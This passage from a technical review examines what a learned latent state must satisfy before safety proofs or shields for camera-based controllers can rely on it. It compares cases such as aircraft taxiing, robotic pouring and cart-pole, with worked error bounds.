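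The later version also tests whether a controller chooses the right action when it receives a reconstructed image. With the most accurate design, the controller chose correctly for 98.0% of Cart Pole images without label noise and 94.0% at the highest noise level. For Lunar Lander, the figures were 93.0% and 87.1%. If errors were independent, a controller that is right 94% of the time would complete 30 steps without a wrong action only 16% of the time. One wrong push may not topple the pole, but a verifier would have to account for that error.

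A third task in the later version uses a simulated model car called Donkey Car, and the unknown constant is the distance between its axles. The simulator does not provide the true distance, so nobody can check the learned value against it.

Closed-loop proofs exist for systems in which a variable with a physical meaning feeds the image generator. The braking proofs by Akinwande and colleagues, for example, cover a stated range of sun altitudes. Their generator separates the latent variables by function. The car's state determines the layout of the scene, while the sun's altitude can only strengthen, weaken or shift whole layers of the image. This separation keeps the altitude from moving the obstacle, but it may also make shadows harder to draw, since their length depends on the altitude.

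The proof involves neither an encoder nor a learned latent rule, however, so the condition v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)) never comes into play.

Geng and colleagues, who work in the same research group as Peper, Mao and Ruchkin, also generate images from the physical state, so their verifier can split cells along named variables. On CartPole, splitting along the variable that most affects the controller's actions left 8.2% of the starting states undecided, compared with 21.9% when halving every variable for the same computing time.

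A guarantee about a learned latent rule is also possible without physical names. In *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), the latent state consists of the current code and its recent changes, which can represent motion. The learned rule predicts the next latent state with an error e:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t)) + e(t)

where u is the action. Conformal prediction supplies a set that contains e with a chosen probability, and a planner uses this set to allow for wrong predictions. A second network scores how safe each code is.

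Unlike the interval method, this approach uses its error set to put a calibrated bound on the learned dynamics. But the bound is in latent units, and a trained network determines the boundary between safe and unsafe. If that network gives a high score to codes from the runway's edge, the planner can stay within its calculated limits while the aircraft leaves the runway.

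## What the cases require of a latent state

The failures and unproved assumptions in these systems lead to five requirements that a latent state must meet before a proof or a shield can rely on it.

1. A program can read the labels in the safety property from the latent state, with a known limit on the error.
2. The latent state contains every quantity that safety depends on.
3. Predicted changes in the latent state match the physical changes, within a known limit.
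4. The latent state is small and simple enough for a verifier or a shield to compute with.
5. A monitor detects inputs for which these limits may not hold.

### Labels with a limited error

A safety property concerns physical facts, such as whether an aircraft has left the runway. The learned discrete model copied labels for such facts from the simulator without error, but a network that reads images, such as TaxiNet, makes mistakes. A shield can allow for these mistakes by adding a margin if their size has a known limit.

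In the braking car example, with exact measurements and a speed of 10 metres per second, the shield permits "continue" from 15 metres. Suppose instead that a camera network estimates the distance and speed, with errors of at most 1 metre and 0.5 metres per second (limits invented for illustration). When the estimated speed is 10 metres per second, the car may be moving at 10.5.

- Stopping distance: 10.5²/(2 × 5) ≈ 11.03 metres
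- Distance covered in one more period: 10.5 × 0.5 = 5.25 metres
- Allowance for the distance error: 1 metre
- New threshold: 11.03 + 5.25 + 1 ≈ 17.3 metres

The errors therefore add 2.3 metres to the threshold. Slightly more than half of this comes from the speed error, whose contribution grows with speed. At 20 metres per second, the same speed error alone would add 2.3 metres.

### Every quantity that safety depends on

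A single camera frame does not show speed. If the network reported only the distance, the shield would have to use the car's top speed. For a top speed of 20 metres per second, the threshold would be 40 + 10 + 1 = 51 metres. This is safe but far too cautious for a slow car. If the speed had no upper limit, no distance would be safe.

The same distinction applies to quantities that an encoder drops. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues turn it into a test that can be run before training a controller. The test checks whether the safety margin depends on any hidden component that grows by itself. If the margin does, then under their conditions no continuous function of the latent state can certify safety.

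*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a latent state as safe only if the encoder maps no unsafe physical state to it. Safe physical states are therefore not counted as safe if they share a latent state with even one unsafe physical state.

Mootz and colleagues measure how much caution this causes by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. To stop every recorded hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every action in any cell that contains a hazard. If 40 of 100 safe actions lie in such cells, the filter must refuse those 40 too. The team calls this share of safe actions, here 40%, the overlap.

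In their maze with a movable block, the overlap was 96–97% for the world model's latent state and 44–46% for the separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Adding safety labels to the world model's training reduced the overlap only to 94–96%. The filters they tested refused fewer safe actions than these percentages suggest, because a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell.

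A missing quantity is also harder to notice in a learned state than in a designed one. Kim and colleagues describe the difference as "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". An engineer who lists temperature as a state variable knows that a colour camera doesn't measure it, and can track the uncertainty. A learned latent state may not represent temperature, and nothing in the model would indicate that it is missing.

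### Predicted changes that match the physical ones

A shield that looks several steps ahead applies its prediction rule repeatedly, so errors accumulate. Three numbers determine how fast:

- ε is the largest error in the starting state.
- δ is the largest error that the rule makes in one step from an exact state.
- L is the largest factor by which one step of the rule can increase the distance between two states.

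If the predicted state is a distance e from the true one, the next prediction is off by at most Le + δ. The rule stretches the existing error by at most L, then adds up to δ of its own. After one step the error is at most Lε + δ, and after two it is at most L²ε + Lδ + δ. After H steps, the terms with δ form a geometric series, and the limit is

Lᴴε + δ(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1 this becomes ε + Hδ.

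Again with invented numbers, let ε = 0.2 metres, δ = 0.05 metres, L = 1.05 and H = 20. Since 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65, the starting error grows to 0.53 metres and the one-step errors add 1.65 metres. The prediction can therefore be off by about 2.2 metres, a figure that depends strongly on L, and the shield has to treat every position within that distance of the predicted one as possible.

| L | Largest error after 20 steps |
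|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.46 m |
| 1 | 1.2 m |
| 1.05 | 2.2 m |
| 1.2 | 17 m |

When L is below 1, the error never exceeds the larger of ε and δ/(1 − L). Lutkus and colleagues prove a bound of this form for controllers that steadily bring a latent state back to a target. Their measure of one-step error resembles the transition loss of the learned discrete model, but they need its maximum over all states in the region they certify, not its average.

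Conformal prediction can bound the one-step error. *Pixels to Proofs* divides its accepted error rate among the steps of a plan so that the chosen probability applies to the whole plan.

Accurate predictions do not show that the latent state contains what safety depends on. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders to compress a cart-pole system's four state variables into two numbers. Half were also trained so that a linear formula could recover the cart's position from these numbers. These 30 had a larger average prediction error than the others (1.29 compared with 0.96) but were far better suited to a safety guarantee.

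The team measured safety on a scale from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its edge. Among states that an ordinary encoder could not distinguish, this measure varied by an estimated 0.80 (the median over encoders), or 1.6 metres of track. For the encoders that retained the position, it varied by 0.03, or about 6 centimetres. The estimated margins left a usable safe region for 29 of those 30 encoders, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that kept the cart on the track. All the encoders received the physical state instead of images, and the margins are estimated from samples, not proven.

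### A form small enough to compute with

This requirement conflicts with the need to keep all relevant information. A verifier that divides a latent space into cells treats all states in a cell alike, so coarse cells mix safe states with unsafe ones even if the encoder kept them apart. For the separate safety encoder in the maze, the overlap was 52–54% with 50 latent cells, 44–46% with 100 and 37% with 200. Finer cells reduce the overlap, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of latent variables.

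A shield also has to finish its calculation before the next action. The planner in *Pixels to Proofs* tracks a set of possible latent states along one planned path instead of using cells, and it took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step on a powerful graphics card. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would travel 1.8 to 3.3 metres in that time.

### Detecting inputs outside the valid range

Every limit so far comes from particular data or a particular model of the scene. A taxiing proof based on dry images does not cover rain, and the sweets filter failed with M&M's. The system therefore needs a way to detect when its limits may no longer apply, and a safe fallback.

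*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that becomes more cautious as its predictions get worse. After each step, it compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image. It uses the recent differences to calculate a set of plausible prediction errors, and judges an action by the lowest safety value in that set. Adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that adjusts during operation, determines the size of the set. This method controls the error rate over the long run, but not at each step.

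*Pixels to Proofs* instead restricts the plan. The planner has to keep all predicted states inside an ellipsoid that encloses most of the latent states in the calibration data.

Both methods use only the latent state, so neither can detect a quantity that the encoder drops. Detecting it would require another measurement or a monitor that takes the image as input.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Labels with limited error | Relevant quantities present | Changes predicted within a limit | Small enough | Detects invalid inputs |
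|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks | Yes, if the instruments are accurate | Yes, for the stated properties | No dynamics in the proofs | Mostly: five inputs, but some checks ran out of time | No |
| Water-tank shield | Yes, from the water level | Yes | Yes, if the hand-written model covers the tank | Yes: 602 game states | No |
| Taxiing with generated images | Yes, in metres and degrees | Position and heading, but not weather | Motion yes, camera images no | Yes: 16,384 cells | No |
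| Landing with a geometric camera | Yes | Yes, for a scene of two lines | Yes, within the simple scene | Yes: 4,096 cubes | No |
| Perception contract | Yes, if the contract holds | Yes, if the engineers chose the right state | Yes, from known equations | Yes, for a network of any size | No |
| Taxiing with a conformal shield | With a chosen probability | Position and heading bands | Yes, if the engineers' model is right | Yes: 15 states | No |
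| Learned discrete model | Exact, from the simulator | Not guaranteed | Only a bound too loose to use | Yes: 512 to 16,384 states | No |
| Steering checked by regions (SEVIN) | Commands only, not physical facts | Not shown | No dynamics in the proofs | Yes: eight numbers | No |
| Latent safety filter for sweets | Learned, without a limit | Only what the cameras show | No limit | Only with an approximate solution | Only in a later version |
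| *Pixels to Proofs* | Learned, with a calibrated threshold | Not shown | With a chosen probability, in latent units | Yes, at up to 0.65 seconds per step | Partly, through the ellipsoid |

No system in the table meets all five requirements for a physical machine with a camera. The systems with the strongest entries for labels and dynamics use states that engineers defined by hand. The systems that can handle soft objects and cluttered scenes have the weakest error bounds.

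### What a proof needs and what a shield needs

A proof about a controller has to cover everything the controller acts on. Suppose a latent vector has 64 numbers, and the first two are the aircraft's crosstrack position and heading error. If the controller reads all 64, a shadow on the runway might change its steering through one of the other 62. A proof that steering keeps the aircraft on the runway for all positions and headings would then be invalid if it ignored those 62 numbers, even if the first two were accurate.

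Several methods can close this gap. The taxiing network has only two outputs, so its steering rule cannot use anything else. A verifier can also let the unnamed numbers take every value in their range, as Katz and colleagues did with the inputs of their image generator, although this widens the result. Delgrange and colleagues replace the controller with a distilled policy that reads only the code.

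A shield does not need any of this, because it checks the action, not how the controller chose it. It can have its own encoder and sensors. It needs an accurate state and a fallback that is safe whenever it blocks an action.

Mootz and colleagues call a state recoverable if braking from it, which is the fallback, avoids every contact and leaves the ball at rest. Braking from a recoverable state leads only to other recoverable states, so the ball can leave them only when the filter accepts a hazardous action. If the filter is calibrated to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions, the probability of leaving them in one step is at most 2%.

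This is a weak guarantee for a long run. If each of 60 steps independently carried the full 2% risk, the total risk would be about 70%. The actual risk is lower because most proposed actions are not hazards. But the calibration data came from random actions, and the team leaves it to future work to extend the guarantee to actions that a planner proposes.

The colour-only wax filter usually took over in time, but it had no working fallback and left the pan on the heat. Kim and colleagues conclude that a filter may learn that it should intervene without learning how.

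With shielding, the proof must cover the shield's own state estimate, prediction rule and fallback instead of the controller, which helps if those are simpler than the controller. Shielding does not help an aircraft that is just above the runway and has no safe alternative to landing. A shield alone also does not show that a controller completes its task, whereas the taxiing proof also established that the aircraft converges to the centre of the runway.

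### The case for physical names

Researchers disagree about which of these requirements matter most and how to meet them. Ivan Ruchkin's group at the University of Florida argues that latent variables need physical names. Delgrange and colleagues require only exact labels and equivalent behaviour. Andrea Bajcsy's group at Carnegie Mellon University works with calibrated failure classifiers, and Corina Păsăreanu, Ravi Mangal and colleagues model perception errors instead of the latent state. This summary simplifies the four positions, and each group has produced some of the best evidence against its own.

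Peper and colleagues, from Ruchkin's group, write that verification through an image generator "does not provide guarantees for the physical world" because its latent variables have no physical meaning. The taxiing proof does not fit this argument well. Its conclusion is about metres and degrees, and only the generator's two extra inputs lack names. The proof still needs evidence that the generator covers the images the camera delivers, and naming those inputs would not provide it. Akinwande and colleagues named one of their inputs after the sun's altitude and still had no formal guarantee about a real camera. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between a world model and the real world has yet to be quantified.

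The results in *Pixels to Proofs* also count against a strict requirement that latent states have named variables. Its latent state has none, but its planner kept a rope away from an obstacle in all 35 simulated runs. A latent safety filter like the one Bajcsy's group developed kept the rope clear in 37% of runs, and the same planner without margins for prediction errors did so in 69% to 78%. In a task where a gripper had to stay below 9 centimetres, the full method was safe in 33 of 35 runs. Even in the rope task, 35 runs are few enough that the true violation rate could still be about 8%.

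However, named physical quantities contributed to this success. The researchers trained the obstacle classifier on images they had labelled with the simulator's own rule, which uses these quantities. Lutkus and colleagues likewise need no names for their latent coordinates, but they start from a known set of safe physical states and an encoder that takes the physical state as input.

This evidence better fits a weaker version of the position, in which only the latent variables that appear in the safety property need names and measured values. The cart encoders support this version, since making just one relevant quantity recoverable reduced the confusion between safe and unsafe states by a factor of 25.

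### Equivalent behaviour and exact labels

Bisimulation, the standard on which the learned discrete model is based, most precisely defines what a latent state may leave out. It also correctly identifies failures in the other approaches.

A full bottle and an empty one have the same label as long as no rice is on the table, but tilting them has different results. They are therefore not equivalent, and a colour-only latent state that merges them fails the standard. TaxiNet's single confusion matrix fails it too, because two aircraft with the same position and heading face very different risks in bright and dark conditions. The state would have to include the lighting.

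The standard is hard to meet. The two bottles look the same in camera images, which also come without exact labels. Delgrange and colleagues' bounds were too loose to show that their own codes come close to meeting it.

### A calibrated failure classifier

The methods of Bajcsy's group apply where nobody can write down a state, as with the sweets and the fried egg. Calibration then limits the share of failures that the filter misses. This limit holds for any latent state as long as new data resemble the calibration data, though a poor latent state does harm in other ways.

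One measure of a filter is the number of harmless actions it refuses. Kim and colleagues tested two calibrated shields for a robot pouring rice, each in 50 trials with full bottles and 50 with empty ones. With full bottles, the colour-only shield and the shield with touch sensors each let the robot spill rice in 7 of 50 trials, close to the 12% target. With empty bottles, where pouring was harmless, the colour-only shield stopped the arm in 82% of trials and the shield with touch sensors stopped it in 40%.

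The other is how the misses are distributed. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the filter that could not see the block met its overall limit but missed the block's hazards far more often.

Calibration alone is therefore not enough, and Bajcsy's group does not claim that it is. Nakamura and colleagues say their filter is meant to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". Kim and colleagues devote their paper to when that representation is good enough.

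### Bounding the errors of perception

Ruchkin's group mainly asks for a known map to physical quantities, with a stated error. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues meet this demand without naming any latent variable, because they state the errors of the network's final estimate in physical terms.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the state and model how it changes. Scarbro and colleagues assume that engineers can describe mathematically the part of the environment that affects safety. That is realistic for an aircraft on a taxiway but not for an open bag of sweets, where there is no obvious alternative to the classifiers that Bajcsy's group uses.

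A model of perception errors also covers only the conditions it lists, as the bright and dark TaxiNet images showed. A latent state that lacks a relevant quantity has the same weakness. The latent state can also help in practice, since the guard built from TaxiNet's unnamed internal values removed many of the network's errors.

### Readable by people and checkable by machine

These positions partly concern different properties, because a latent state can be easy for people to read but hard for a machine to check, or the reverse. In the braking benchmark, a larger network estimated the distance to the obstacle in metres more accurately, but the verifier proved far fewer cells safe with it. Mao and Ruchkin's method learned masses that were correctly named but about five times too large.

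Conversely, a model checker can easily process the CartPole code, even though six of its nine bits have no assigned meaning. In the maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues trained one classifier on the true positions and speeds and another of the same kind on the 20 numbers from the safety encoder, 16 of which are unnamed. At the 2% limit, the filter with the true state refused 26% of safe actions, while the one with the learned numbers refused 16%. The learned numbers were probably easier to use because training had already arranged them to separate safe from hazardous actions. The ranking was less clear when a planner used the filters. The filter with the true state allowed contacts in 3% of runs, compared with 7% for the other.

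People need to read a latent state mainly where it connects to the physical world. Someone has to confirm that "level above 99 litres" is the right label for a tank about to overflow, or that a training set includes wet runways. The variables between the sensor and the label can be unreadable if a machine can check what they preserve and how they change.
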